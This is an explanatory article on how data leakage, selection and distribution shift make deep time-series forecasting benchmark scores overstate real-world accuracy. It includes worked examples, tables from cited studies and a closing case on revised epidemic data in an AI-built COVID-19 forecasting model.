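# Why Benchmark Scores Can Overstate How Well Deep Forecasting Models Hold Up Under Distribution Shift

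## How forecasting benchmarks score models

Time series forecasting means predicting a quantity's later values from its earlier ones, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from the demand of recent weeks. Statisticians have done this with compact equations since the 1970s. Over the past decade, machine-learning researchers have turned to deep forecasting models, many-layered neural networks that learn from large amounts of past data. They compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of public data with agreed rules for training, testing and measuring error.

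Anyone who relies on a benchmark score assumes that a model's error in later use will resemble its error in the test, but that assumption can fail badly. In *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) describe how well-calibrated models of electricity demand made errors several times their usual size during the COVID-19 lockdowns. Such a gap can come from a change in the world, but part of it can also come from how researchers produced the score.

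### One series, cut into windows

Suppose a hospital counts its emergency admissions for 100 days, and each evening its planners forecast the counts for the next three days. The moment they make a forecast is the forecast origin. If the origin is the evening of day 80, the forecast may use only data available by then. The model receives a stretch of recent values called the lookback window, which covers days 74 to 80 if it is seven days long. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that the model must forecast. Here it is three, so the targets are days 81 to 83.

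To test a model on this record, a researcher usually divides it in order of time, which is called a chronological split. The model learns from days 1 to 70, the training set. The researcher uses days 71 to 80, the validation set, to choose settings such as the size of the network or when to stop training. The model's error on days 81 to 100, the test set, is its score.

One series yields many examples because the researcher slides the window along it. Days 1 to 7 predict days 8 to 10, days 2 to 8 predict days 9 to 11, and so on, for a total of 61 training examples. The test set gives 18 examples, with origins from day 80 to day 97. The first test input consists of validation days, which is valid because those days are already in the past at that origin. Scoring forecasts this way, as the origin moves forward, is called rolling-origin evaluation.

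The size of the step affects how much evidence the test provides. With one-day steps, neighbouring targets overlap and most test days count three times, so 18 forecasts provide much less evidence than 18 separate ones would. TIME, a benchmark of 50 fresh datasets (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), instead uses steps of a full horizon, which would leave six forecasts in the hospital example. *fev-bench*, Amazon's benchmark of 100 tasks (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), uses at most 20 origins per task and only one for the largest datasets.

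### The standard datasets and protocol

Early deep-learning papers on forecasting each chose their own four to six datasets and followed no common rules, according to Qiao and colleagues. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced common rules in *Informer*. Their model is a Transformer, a neural network that relates the parts of its input to one another through learned weights called attention. They also published the ETT (Electricity Transformer Temperature) data, with two years of oil temperature and six load readings from electrical transformers in two counties in China. They trained on 12 months, validated on 4 and tested on 4. They normalised the inputs, moved the test window one step at a time, and reported squared and absolute errors averaged over all variables.

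The familiar horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps come from *Autoformer* (2021), which followed *Informer* within months and used a lookback of 96. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) credits them to *Informer*, as is common, but Zhou and colleagues used 24, 48, 168, 336 and 720 steps for the hourly ETT data in that paper. Their Weather data were hourly records from the United States, whereas the dataset now called Weather is German. Qiao and colleagues treat the two papers together as the first standardised benchmark for long horizons and the one forecasting researchers adopted most widely.

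The usual collection has nine datasets, four of them versions of ETT.

| Dataset | Contents | Series | Time steps | Interval | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Oil temperature and load of electricity transformers, 2016–2018 | 7 | 17,420 | 1 hour | 30 days |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same quantities at finer intervals | 7 | 69,680 | 15 minutes | 7.5 days |
| Electricity | Consumption of individual clients, 2012–2014 | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour | 30 days |
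| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco freeways, 2015–2016 | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour | 30 days |
| Weather | Temperature, humidity and other readings in Germany, 2020 | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes | 5 days |
| Exchange | Exchange rates of eight countries, 1990–2016 | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day | 720 days |
| ILI | Influenza-like illness in the United States, 2002–2021 | 7 | 966 | 1 week | 60 weeks |

These descriptions follow *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Its summary table gives the ETTm interval as five minutes, and *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figure. The interval must be fifteen minutes, because ETTm has exactly four times as many steps as the hourly ETTh. As the last column of the table above shows, 720 steps span five days of weather but about two years of exchange rates. ILI is so short that it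 has its own horizons of 24 to 60 weeks.

The protocol has changed little since then. *PMDformer* (2026) still splits ETT 6:2:2 and the other datasets 7:1:2, and it uses the same four horizons. But papers choose their own lookback window, which is 96 steps in *Autoformer* and 720 in *PMDformer*. Most of the datasets have strong daily, weekly or yearly cycles that continue from the training period into the test period, which Saqur and colleagues consider a weakness of the whole collection.

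Before training, the researcher standardises each series, subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. The errors stay on that scale, so that oil temperatures and road sensors can share one average. If $W$ is the number of test windows, $D$ the number of series and $H$ the horizon, the published score is

$$R=\frac{1}{WDH}\sum_{w=1}^{W}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ell\left(z_{w,d,h},\hat z_{w,d,h}\right)$$

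where $z$ is the standardised outcome, $\hat z$ the forecast and $\ell$ the squared or absolute error.

Standardisation also gives the squared error a rough reference point, because always predicting the training mean would score about 1 if the test period varied around that mean as much as the training period did. At 96 steps, DLinear, a linear model from Zeng and colleagues, scores 0.140 on Electricity and 0.410 on Traffic. It scores 2.215 on ILI at 24 weeks, probably because influenza in the test years ranged well beyond what the training years contained. The margins between competing models are far smaller. In a typical results table that Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto reproduce, three recent methods score 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on ETTm1 at 96 steps, so even a slight bias in the test could reorder them.

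### The competing models

The simplest baseline is the naive forecast, which repeats the last value or the value from one season ago. Among classical statistical methods, ARIMA forecasts from weighted past values and past errors, and exponential smoothing averages past values, giving older ones less weight. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, consider both methods still valuable and think exponential smoothing is less likely than complex methods to fit noise.

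Linear models compute each future value as a weighted sum of the values in the lookback window. DLinear does this separately for the trend and the remainder. Recurrent networks process the series step by step, updating an internal memory. Convolutional networks, such as TimesNet, pass small learned filters along the series to pick up local patterns. Transformers, such as PatchTST and iTransformer, are the most common models in current comparisons. *OLinear* (2025), for example, compares its model with six Transformers, four linear-based models and one convolutional model, but no naive or classical methods.

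A pretrained forecaster, or time series foundation model, is trained once on many series and then applied to new ones. TimesFM and Toto are examples. Forecasting a series without training on it is called zero-shot forecasting. *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog, explains that this lets an organisation use one model for all its series instead of building and maintaining a separate one for each.

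### Measures of error

For outcomes $y_1,\dots,y_H$ and forecasts $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_H$, the mean squared error and the mean absolute error are

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}(y_h-\hat y_h)^2,\qquad \mathrm{MAE}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}|y_h-\hat y_h|.$$

If a hospital forecasts 25 admissions on each of three days and then sees 26, 25 and 30, the mean absolute error (MAE) is (1 + 0 + 5)/3 = 2 and the mean squared error (MSE) is (1 + 0 + 25)/3 ≈ 8.7. Almost all of the MSE comes from the third day.

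Both depend on the units of the data. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) removes them by dividing the MAE by the average error of a naive forecast on the past data:

$$\mathrm{MASE}=\frac{\mathrm{MAE}}{a},\qquad a=\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|.$$

Here $T$ is the number of past values and $m$ is the length of a season, or 1 if the naive forecast repeats the last value. If the last four counts were 20, 24, 21 and 23, then $a$ = (4 + 3 + 2)/3 = 3 and the MASE is 2/3 ≈ 0.67. The naive forecast need not score 1 on the test data. Repeating the last count, 23, would have missed by 3, 2 and 7 and scored 1.33, because $a$ is the average one-day change in the past, while the test forecasts extend up to three days ahead. Because $a$ is computed only from past values, the MASE of every model, including the naive one, also tends to rise when a series becomes more volatile after the origin.

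Epidemic forecasters usually publish ranges as well as a single number. An 80% interval, for instance, should contain the outcome four times in five. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should miss a share $\alpha$ of outcomes, the interval score is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac2\alpha\max(l-y,0)+\frac2\alpha\max(y-u,0).$$

The first term penalises width and the other two penalise a miss. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines $K$ such intervals with the median forecast $\tilde y$:

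$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12|y-\tilde y|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

If a model forecasts a median of 100 and an 80% interval from 80 to 130, and the outcome is 140, the interval score is 50 + 10 × 10 = 150 and the weighted interval score (WIS) is (20 + 0.1 × 150)/1.5 ≈ 23.3. The main score for ranges in *fev-bench* is a scaled quantile loss, which is closely related to the WIS.

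Relative WIS is the model's WIS divided by that of a reference model on the same forecasts:

$$\mathrm{relative\ WIS}=\frac{\mathrm{WIS}_{\mathrm{model}}}{\mathrm{WIS}_{\mathrm{reference}}}.$$

If the reference scores 30, the relative WIS is 23.3/30 ≈ 0.78. A model with a relative WIS below 1 beats the reference. Relative WIS can improve even when the model's forecasts get worse. For example, if the model's WIS rises from 20 to 60 in a new epidemic wave while the reference's rises from 25 to 100, relative WIS falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

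### Kinds of change

Any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later is a distribution shift. A simple equation separates the main varieties:

$$y_t-\mu=\phi\,(y_{t-1}-\mu)+\sigma\varepsilon_t.$$

Today's value differs from the mean $\mu$ by a fraction $\phi$ of yesterday's difference, plus a random shock $\varepsilon_t$ of typical size $\sigma$. A change in level alters $\mu$, and a change in scale alters $\sigma$. If the hospital takes over a neighbouring hospital's patients, admissions may double while the pattern of ups and downs stays the same. A change in dynamics alters $\phi$, and so how the future depends on the past. If admissions are ten above the mean today, the expected number tomorrow is nine above the mean when $\phi = 0.9$, but only three above when $\phi = 0.3$.

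Many deep models are designed to handle the first kind through instance normalization. They subtract each input window's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and undo both steps on the forecast. Once the whole lookback window lies after a change of level, the normalized input looks as it did before the change. This rescaling can't correct for a change in $\phi$, because the correct forecast for the same input is now different.

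A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a series, and it can alter any or all of the series' level, scale and dynamics. The COVID-19 lockdowns were a structural break for electricity demand. Winter Storm Uri, which struck Texas in February 2021, combined record heating demand with frozen power plants and sensor outages. It was not a structural break, because the blackout lasted only days, although Zhao and colleagues rightly give it equal weight as a failure of forecasting. A forecaster can return to the old data after a storm, but after a break those data may mislead for as long as they stay in the training set.

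### Three parts of the gap

The difference between a published score and the error in use can now be split into parts. Take one forecasting method, one error measure and one horizon, and let

- $R_{\mathrm{rep}}$ be the published score,
- $R_{\mathrm{clean}}$ the score without leakage, that is, without information the model could not have had at the forecast origin or that comes from the test data,
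- $R_{\mathrm{fresh}}$ the score on new data from the same conditions,
- $R_{\mathrm{dep}}$ the score after deployment.

Then

$$R_{\mathrm{dep}}-R_{\mathrm{rep}}=(R_{\mathrm{clean}}-R_{\mathrm{rep}})+(R_{\mathrm{fresh}}-R_{\mathrm{clean}})+(R_{\mathrm{dep}}-R_{\mathrm{fresh}}).$$

The first bracket, the leakage term, includes the effect of benchmark data in a pretrained forecaster's training corpus. The second, the selection term, arises when researchers try many variants and publish the one that happened to suit the test set. Only the third, the shift term, concerns a change in the world.

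The equation is always true because the middle scores cancel, so it is not evidence of anything by itself. The total gap alone is not enough to work out the three terms. Suppose the four scores, in the order of the list, are 0.30, 0.34, 0.37 and 0.52. The gap of 0.22 is then the sum of 0.04 from leakage, 0.03 from selection and 0.15 from shift. If the deployed model had scored 0.30 instead, the gap would have been zero, because a shift term of −0.07 would have canceled the other two.

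Any of the terms can be negative. Removing leaked data normally raises the error, but it can lower it if that data came from a period unlike the test period and misled the model. Selection favours lucky results, but a particular batch of new data may be easier to forecast than the test data. An epidemic model tested on a large wave will usually make smaller absolute errors when deployed in a quiet season.

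The split also depends on the order of the steps, because fixing a leak can change which variant the researchers would have picked. $R_{\mathrm{fresh}}$ is hard to observe because new data arrive later, when conditions have usually changed at least a little. An estimate of the selection term that relies on new data therefore usually includes some effect of distribution shift.

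## Random splits and other leaks of future data

Machine-learning practitioners usually shuffle their examples and keep about a fifth of them for testing. This works for unrelated photographs, but windows cut from one time series overlap heavily, so shuffling them puts most of the test answers into the training set. The published forecast error can therefore be too low even without any distribution shift.

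### How overlapping windows leak

An hourly series might be divided into windows with a lookback of 96 hours, a horizon of 24 hours and a stride of one hour, so each window starts one hour after the last. The window with its origin at hour 1,000 has hours 905 to 1,000 as inputs and hours 1,001 to 1,024 as targets. The next window has hours 906 to 1,001 as inputs and hours 1,002 to 1,025 as targets, so the two share 95 of their 96 inputs and 23 of their 24 targets.

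Suppose each window is assigned at random, with an 80% chance of training and a 20% chance of testing, and window 1,000 lands in the test set. Its neighbours have their origins at hours 999 and 1,001. The chance that both are also in the test set is 0.2² = 0.04, so about 96% of test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in training. More distant windows leak too. Hour 1,010 is a target in 23 other windows, of which about 18 on average are in training.

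How much a model gains from a random split depends on how much it can memorise. Suppose each hour's value is the previous value plus an unpredictable shock with variance $\sigma^2$. Without leaked data, the best forecast repeats the last value. Its expected squared error is $\sigma^2$ one hour ahead, $2\sigma^2$ two hours ahead and $24\sigma^2$ a day ahead, which averages $12.5\sigma^2$ over the horizon. A model that has memorised its training windows can find the one most like the test input, nearly always one that starts an hour earlier or later, and copy its targets. Each copied value differs from the true value by one shock, so the average error is about $\sigma^2$. The test would show a twelvefold reduction in error, even though no real forecast of this series can beat repeating the last value.

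Deleting the overlapping windows from the training set does not fix a random split. A training window shares at least one target with 46 other windows, and it can stay only if none of them is in the test set. The chance of that is $0.8^{46}$, or about one in 29,000. The hourly ETT series yields roughly 17,300 windows of this size, so usually none would be left.

A chronological split has only one boundary, and the number of windows to drop there is easy to derive. Let $s$ be the last training origin and $t$ the first test origin. The training targets end at $s+H$ and the test targets start at $t+1$, so they stay apart if

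$$s+H\le t,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad t-s\ge H.$$

Consecutive origins are one step apart, so the researcher must drop the $H-1$ windows between $s$ and $t$, which is 23 windows for a horizon of 24. With a stride of $k$ steps, the number is $\lceil H/k\rceil-1$.

Splitting the series before making the windows automatically drops training windows whose targets run past the split. In the hospital example, the training days end at day 70, so the last training origin is day 67. The first validation origin is day 70, and the windows from days 68 and 69 are dropped. Keeping the test inputs separate from the training targets would mean dropping $L+H-1$ windows, where $L$ is the lookback, or 119 in the hourly example. This isn't necessary, since test inputs may come from earlier periods. Even a wide gap at the boundary doesn't remove figures that an agency corrected after the origin, or test series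 that were in a pretrained forecaster's training corpus.

### How much a random split lowers the error

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common recurrent network, on 1,462 days of temperature records. After 50 passes through the training data, the root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE) was 1.63 with a random 80/20 split and 1.78 with a sequential one. The random split's error was also about 10% lower than the sequential split's when they added a validation set or used ten-fold cross-validation, which tests each tenth of the data in turn. These differences are modest, partly because the model forecast only one day ahead, so no two windows shared a target. They also combine the effect of leakage with the effect of testing on different days.

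In their main comparison, Albelali and Ahmed kept the data in order and varied only whether they made the windows before or after the split. With a sequential 80/20 split, this choice changed the error by less than 3% in either direction. With ten unshuffled folds, making the windows first lowered the error by 4% in the basic set-up and by 21% for forecasts three days ahead.

Leakage alone probably doesn't explain the full 21%. With a ten-day input window, only about ten of some 1,300 training windows per fold take inputs from the test fold. Making windows inside each fold also changes which days the test covers, and the results varied a lot between runs. At two days ahead, for instance, the error with leakage was 19% lower, but the difference was smaller than the standard deviation of the clean runs.

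*Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Growth in Confirmed COVID-19 Infection Cases* (Yeung, Roewer-Despres and colleagues, 2021) shows memorisation more clearly. The study predicted how much each country's total case count would grow over the next 14 days. It used data from 114 countries between April and September 2020, with government restrictions, cultural indices and current case numbers as inputs. Targets for consecutive days in the same country share 13 of their 14 days. Yeung and colleagues split the examples in three ways, at random, by time, and by country, with no country in both the training and test data for the last split. These are the mean absolute errors on the held-out data.

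| Model | Random split | Chronological split | Split by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.259 | 0.247 | 0.275 |
| Support vector regression | 0.165 | 0.176 | 0.240 |
| AdaBoost | 0.155 | 0.089 | 0.167 |
| Decision tree | 0.039 | 0.114 | 0.207 |
| Random forest | 0.031 | 0.105 | 0.175 |

Ridge regression is a linear model with few coefficients, so it can memorise little, and its error barely depended on the split. A random forest averages many decision trees, which can grow until each training example has its own branch. Under the random split, tuning selected trees grown this far because the validation set leaked in the same way as the test set. The forest's error more than tripled under the chronological split. AdaBoost, which here combined a handful of very shallow trees, did better under the chronological split than under the random one and overtook the forest, so the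 leak changed the models' ranking as well as their scores.

Yeung and colleagues' headline figures need careful interpretation. The best model explained 96% of the variance in the outcome under the random split ($R^2=0.959$) and 51% under the chronological one. But case counts more than doubled within 14 days in 8% of the random split's test examples and in only 1% of the chronological split's. When outcomes vary less, $R^2$ falls even if the errors stay the same size. The split by country is a useful check because it covers the same months as the random split. The forest's error rose almost sixfold under the country split, although some of that increase must come from differences between countries.

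Similar results come from other fields. In a study of mountain pine beetle outbreaks, *Predicting insect outbreaks using machine learning*, a random split overstated the AUC of a nearest-neighbour model by 10%. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. A nearest-neighbour model copies the outcomes of the most similar training examples, much like the memoriser above. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) describes a controlled experiment on artificial data in which classification scores rose steadily as the test windows overlapped more with the training windows.

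### When cross-validation is valid

In $K$-fold cross-validation, a researcher divides the examples at random into $K$ groups and tests on each group in turn, using a model trained on the others. Every example serves as test data once, which is useful when data are scarce. Although the procedure can train on data from after the test period, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation*, proved that it can still be valid for purely autoregressive models, whose only inputs are past values of the series they forecast. The proof requires that the model's errors be uncorrelated.

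The equation used earlier to separate kinds of distribution shift shows why. Each day supplies one example, with yesterday's value as input and today's as target. The mean $\mu$ and the fraction $\phi$ are the same every day, so the model can estimate them from the training examples. It can't predict the shock $\varepsilon_t$, and if the shocks are uncorrelated, the errors on neighbouring days don't help predict it. If the series depends on the last two days but the model uses only one, some of the missing influence stays in the errors. The errors then become correlated, and the training examples nearest the test day contain information about its error. Cross-validation is therefore safest when the model has at least as many lags as the process needs.

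In R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016), Hyndman announced a cross-validation function for neural network autoregressions and wrote that the method works for autoregressions, "which includes many machine learning approaches to time series". That is true of one-step forecasts, but long-horizon benchmarks use overlapping windows, which violate the condition that forecast errors be uncorrelated. If a series is a running sum of shocks, the error of a 24-step forecast is the sum of the next 24 shocks. The error of the forecast made one step later includes 23 of the same shocks, so the two errors have a correlation of 23/24, or 0.96.

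The argument also fails when the process changes. Suppose that $\phi$ was 0.9 in the first half of a long record and 0.3 from then on, including after the record ends, and that $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$. A model fitted to the whole record estimates $\phi$ at about 0.80, because the first half varies more and so gets more weight in the fit. Its mean squared error on future data is 1.27. Cross-validation gives 1.16, which is too low because half of its test days come from the old regime, where the model does well. Training on the first 70% of the record and testing on the rest gives 1.34, which is too high because that model was trained on less of the new regime than the final model will be.

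Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, found the same two biases in real data. They used 11 procedures to estimate a model's error from the first 70% of each of 62 half-hourly, hourly and daily series. They then retrained the model on all of that 70%, measured its error on the remaining 30% and ranked the procedures by how close their estimates were to that error. They used a rule-based regression model that predicted one step ahead, and two other learning methods led to similar conclusions.

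Cross-validation usually underestimated the error on later data, and procedures that respect time order usually overestimated it. Repeated holdout was the most accurate procedure overall. It picks ten random points in the series, trains on the stretch before each one and tests on the stretch just after it. A statistical test classified 31 of the series as stationary, meaning that their mean, variance and correlations over time stay constant. On these series, ordinary cross-validation ranked first and repeated holdout second. On the 31 non-stationary series, cross-validation was among the worst, and a single or repeated holdout was best.

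Cerqueira and colleagues also simulated 1,000 stationary series of 200 values from each of three processes, as Bergmeir and colleagues had done earlier, and likewise found that cross-validation generally beats a single holdout on such series. The ranks show only which procedure came closer, and they varied widely from series to series. None of the three learning methods was a deep network, and the targets were single steps, which don't overlap. With overlapping windows of 24 or more targets, random cross-validation would probably do worse.

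### Scaling and decomposing before the split

Even a chronological split leaks future data if the researcher preprocesses the whole series before splitting it. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* classes this as a failure to keep training and test data separate. The most familiar case is standardising the data with the mean and standard deviation of the whole series instead of those of the training set.

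Suppose admissions at the hospital average 25 a day over the first 80 days and 35 over the last 20. Normalizing with the whole-series mean of 27 makes the training values average below zero, which indicates that later values are higher. Ordinary linear regression with an intercept can't use this information, because shifting and rescaling all the data doesn't change its forecasts once they are converted back to admissions. A network may benefit slightly if training pulls its outputs toward zero, because zero now corresponds to a mean that includes the test period. Instance normalization removes most of this effect by recentring every window.

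A standardised MSE is the raw MSE divided by the variance used for scaling. The whole-series variance is 41 instead of 25 because it includes the jump in level, so the published score falls by 39% even if the forecasts do not change. Published measurements of the scaling leak on its own seem to be lacking, so it is uncertain how much it adds in practice.

Decomposition leaks far more future data. Many forecasters in hydrology and energy first separate a series into components, such as a slow trend, a weekly cycle and fast noise, and then predict each one. They use methods such as wavelet transforms, empirical mode decomposition (EMD) and variational mode decomposition (VMD), which normally compute a component's value at a given time from data before and after that time.

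A three-day centred average is the simplest example. If the hospital's counts on days three, four and five were 21, 23 and 26, the smoothed value for day four is (21 + 23 + 26)/3 = 70/3, or about 23.3. A model given this value on the evening of day four, along with the raw counts 21 and 23, can recover the next day's count exactly: 70 − 21 − 23 = 26. Wavelet transforms leak future values in the same way, but from more days. The lemma in *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) shows that each component of an empirical wavelet transform gives later values the same weight as equally distant earlier ones. EMD draws curves through a series' peaks and troughs, so today's components depend on where the next peak falls.

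Decomposing a complete dataset before splitting it is a common error. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites 15 published works that did this. In hydrology, Du, Zhao and Lei (2017) warned in *The incorrect usage of singular spectral analysis and discrete wavelet transform* that such models show falsely low errors and then make large ones in a proper test.

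Decomposing the test set separately after the split still leaks future data, because the components at each forecast origin depend on later values. One correct method decomposes only the values in the lookback window. Another, walk-forward decomposition, decomposes everything known at the origin and repeats this at each new origin. In both methods, the decomposition is least reliable for the most recent values, which matter most for the forecast, because they are at the edge of the data.

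The leak can also make the forecasts less accurate. *Implementing a new fully stepwise decomposition-based sampling technique* (2023), a study of water levels, describes models trained to predict components that could not have been calculated at the time because they were computed with later data. Recomputing these targets step by step improved the forecasts in most cases. Decomposition did not always help, though, since plain XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was more accurate at one of the three stations.

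In electricity forecasting too, the gain from decomposition is fairly small when it uses no future data. *VMDNet* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2025) decomposed each lookback window separately and fed the components to parallel convolutional networks. On Polish electricity demand at a horizon of 336 hours, the full model had an MSE of 0.231, against 0.249 without decomposition. Keeping the decomposition but merging the parallel networks into one raised the MSE to 0.274, which is worse than using the raw data, so the benefit came from combining decomposition with a suitable network.

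### Updating a model on targets it could not have seen

Rolling-origin evaluation can also leak future data when the model keeps learning during the test. Hewamalage and colleagues' *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* explains that retraining at successive origins legitimately moves data from the test set into the training set. This makes the training and testing code hard to separate, and outsiders have trouble checking that each value moved at the right time. Online forecasting is the extreme case, because the model updates after every new observation.

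An early deep-learning example is FSNet, from *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2022). Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, found that FSNet and its successors had all used a leaky test. They explained it with a lookback of five steps and a horizon of four:

1. At time 10, the model takes the values from times 3 to 7 and predicts times 8 to 11.
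2. At time 11, the researcher scores that forecast and updates the model on the true values from times 8 to 11.
3. The model then takes the values from times 4 to 8 and predicts times 9 to 12.
4. At time 12, the researcher scores this second forecast, although the model has already trained on times 9 to 11.

The inputs of the second forecast end at time 8, so a real four-step forecast would be made then, before the values from times 9 to 11 were known. The model had already learned from those values. In general, $H-1$ of the $H$ scored values are contaminated in this way, which is 23 of 24 for a one-day horizon in hourly data. One-step forecasts do not have this problem.

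Lau and colleagues removed the leak by making the model forecast only unseen values and delaying each full update until all its targets had arrived. They also proposed DSOF, a method with two streams of updates. The slow stream retrains the model on recent windows with complete targets. The fast stream immediately trains a small second network, using the newest observation and filling in the missing targets with the main model's forecasts.

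The table gives their mean squared errors at 24 steps for a model left unchanged after its initial training, the same model with simple delayed updates, and DSOF.

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Delayed updates | DSOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear, Electricity | 14.71 | 9.95 | 4.74 |
| DLinear, ETTh2 | 2.27 | 3.04 | 1.70 |
| DLinear, Traffic | 0.65 | 1.19 | 0.61 |
| PatchTST, Electricity | 16.59 | 9.45 | 5.17 |
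| PatchTST, ETTh2 | 5.21 | 2.76 | 1.93 |
| PatchTST, Traffic | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Simple delayed updates helped PatchTST on all three datasets but made DLinear worse on two. Based on its experiments, *Act Now* (2024) similarly warns that online updating may damage forecasts once the leak is gone. FSNet improved from 19.33 to 2.96 on ETTh2, but much of that gain was recovery from a very poor start, and an unchanged DLinear scored 2.27 on the same task.

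DSOF usually beat the unchanged model, and most of its advantage came from the slow stream. For DLinear on ETTh2 at 24 steps, the slow stream, which retrains on complete recent windows, cut the error from 2.27 to 1.75 by itself, and adding the fast stream brought it to 1.70. But on Electricity, an unchanged iTransformer had a lower error than all seven models updated with DSOF at each of the three horizons Lau and colleagues tested.

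Later work has adopted the corrected rules, and *Unmix Drift* (2026) treats delayed targets as part of the forecasting problem. The remaining gains still depend on how the unchanged model is trained and tested. Lau and colleagues followed earlier practice, training on the first 20% of each series and testing on the last 75%. For ETTh2, this gave four months of training and about fifteen months of testing, so the test period included whole seasons that were missing from the unchanged model's training data. An electricity company would more likely retrain its model every month or so, but the comparison did not include that option.

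## Revised data in retrospective epidemic forecasts

A chronological split keeps later dates out of the training set, but the counts for earlier dates can still include information that arrived later. Health agencies keep correcting their counts for weeks after first publishing them. A researcher who downloads an old series today gets the corrected counts, but a forecaster at the time had only the first, incomplete ones.

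### Why counts change after publication

Weekly counts of hospital admissions combine reports from thousands of hospitals. Some hospitals report late, others correct earlier mistakes, and states occasionally add a backlog of old cases in one batch. Epidemiologists call these revisions backfill. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) therefore treats its latest counts as provisional. In October 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) listed 3,800 admissions "so far reported" for one week and forecast about 3,600 for the week two weeks later. A correction of about 5% to the reported count would be as large as the predicted decline.

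*Back2Future* (Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash, 2021) measures backfill in 21 kinds of COVID-19 data for US states, including deaths, test results and mobility, saved every week from April 2020. In one example, a value first appeared as 223, rose to 236 in the next release, stayed there for a week and then jumped to 404, where it settled, so the first figure was 45% too low. For half of the 21 kinds of data, the first value differed from the final one by an average of 32% or more. Deaths, the forecast target, changed by only about 5% on average but took around three weeks to settle.

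Corrections to flu admissions have usually been small. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, a study of CDC's flu forecasting challenge, 83% of the updates in 2022–23 changed a state's weekly count by fewer than ten admissions. In a small state, though, ten admissions can still be a large share of the total.

### How final figures help a model

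Suppose a state had 95 admissions the week before last. Last week's count first appears as 80 and later rises to 100, and this week's final count will be 105. A forecaster who extends the latest trend sees a fall of 15 and forecasts 65. Someone who repeats the forecast a year later with the revised count sees a rise of 5 and forecasts 105, which is correct. Both used the same method, and neither used a count for a later week.

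Let $y_s^{(t)}$ be the count for week $s$ as published in week $t$, and $y_s^{(\infty)}$ its final value. For simplicity, assume that each week's first count comes out in that same week. If a naive forecast repeats the latest published count, its error $h$ weeks ahead is

$$y_{t+h}^{(\infty)}-y_t^{(t)}=\left(y_{t+h}^{(\infty)}-y_t^{(\infty)}\right)+\left(y_t^{(\infty)}-y_t^{(t)}\right).$$

When a forecast repeats the latest reported count, its error is the real change in admissions plus the later revision to that count. Testing on final figures removes the revision. Suppose the weekly changes are independent with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 admissions, and the revisions have the same mean and spread and are unrelated to the changes. The expected squared error is then 200 one week ahead and 500 four weeks ahead. On final figures it is 100 and 400, so the test leaves out half of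 the expected squared error one week ahead and a fifth of it four weeks ahead.

### An AI-built model against the CDC ensemble

A prominent recent case involves Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), introduced in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* published in May 2026. A large language model writes a forecasting program, which ERA runs and scores. A search procedure then chooses which program the model should rewrite next, favouring high-scoring programs but also trying less explored ones. Each search for this task covered 2,000 programs.

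The task was to forecast weekly COVID-19 admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024/25 season. ERA was compared mainly with the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble, which combines weekly submissions from dozens of teams, each covering the current week and the next three. For each part of the season, ERA chose a program by its WIS on the preceding six weeks and used it on the weeks that followed, so its training, validation and test weeks were in chronological order. The resulting model had an average WIS of 25.9, 11% better than the ensemble's 29.1.

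However, all of ERA's data came from a single snapshot dated 1 May 2025. Aygün and colleagues disclose this in their methods and note that it ignores differences from the data available at each forecast date. The hub teams worked from the counts published at the time. An ERA forecast for January therefore used counts that included months of corrections, while the ensemble relied on provisional ones.

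In August 2026, two researchers re-analysed the forecasts and sorted them by how much CDC had later revised the last data point. The relative WIS was 0.69 where the revision exceeded 25%, but 1.00 where it was at most 1%, meaning ERA's model did no better than the ensemble there. They attributed the gain to the leak.

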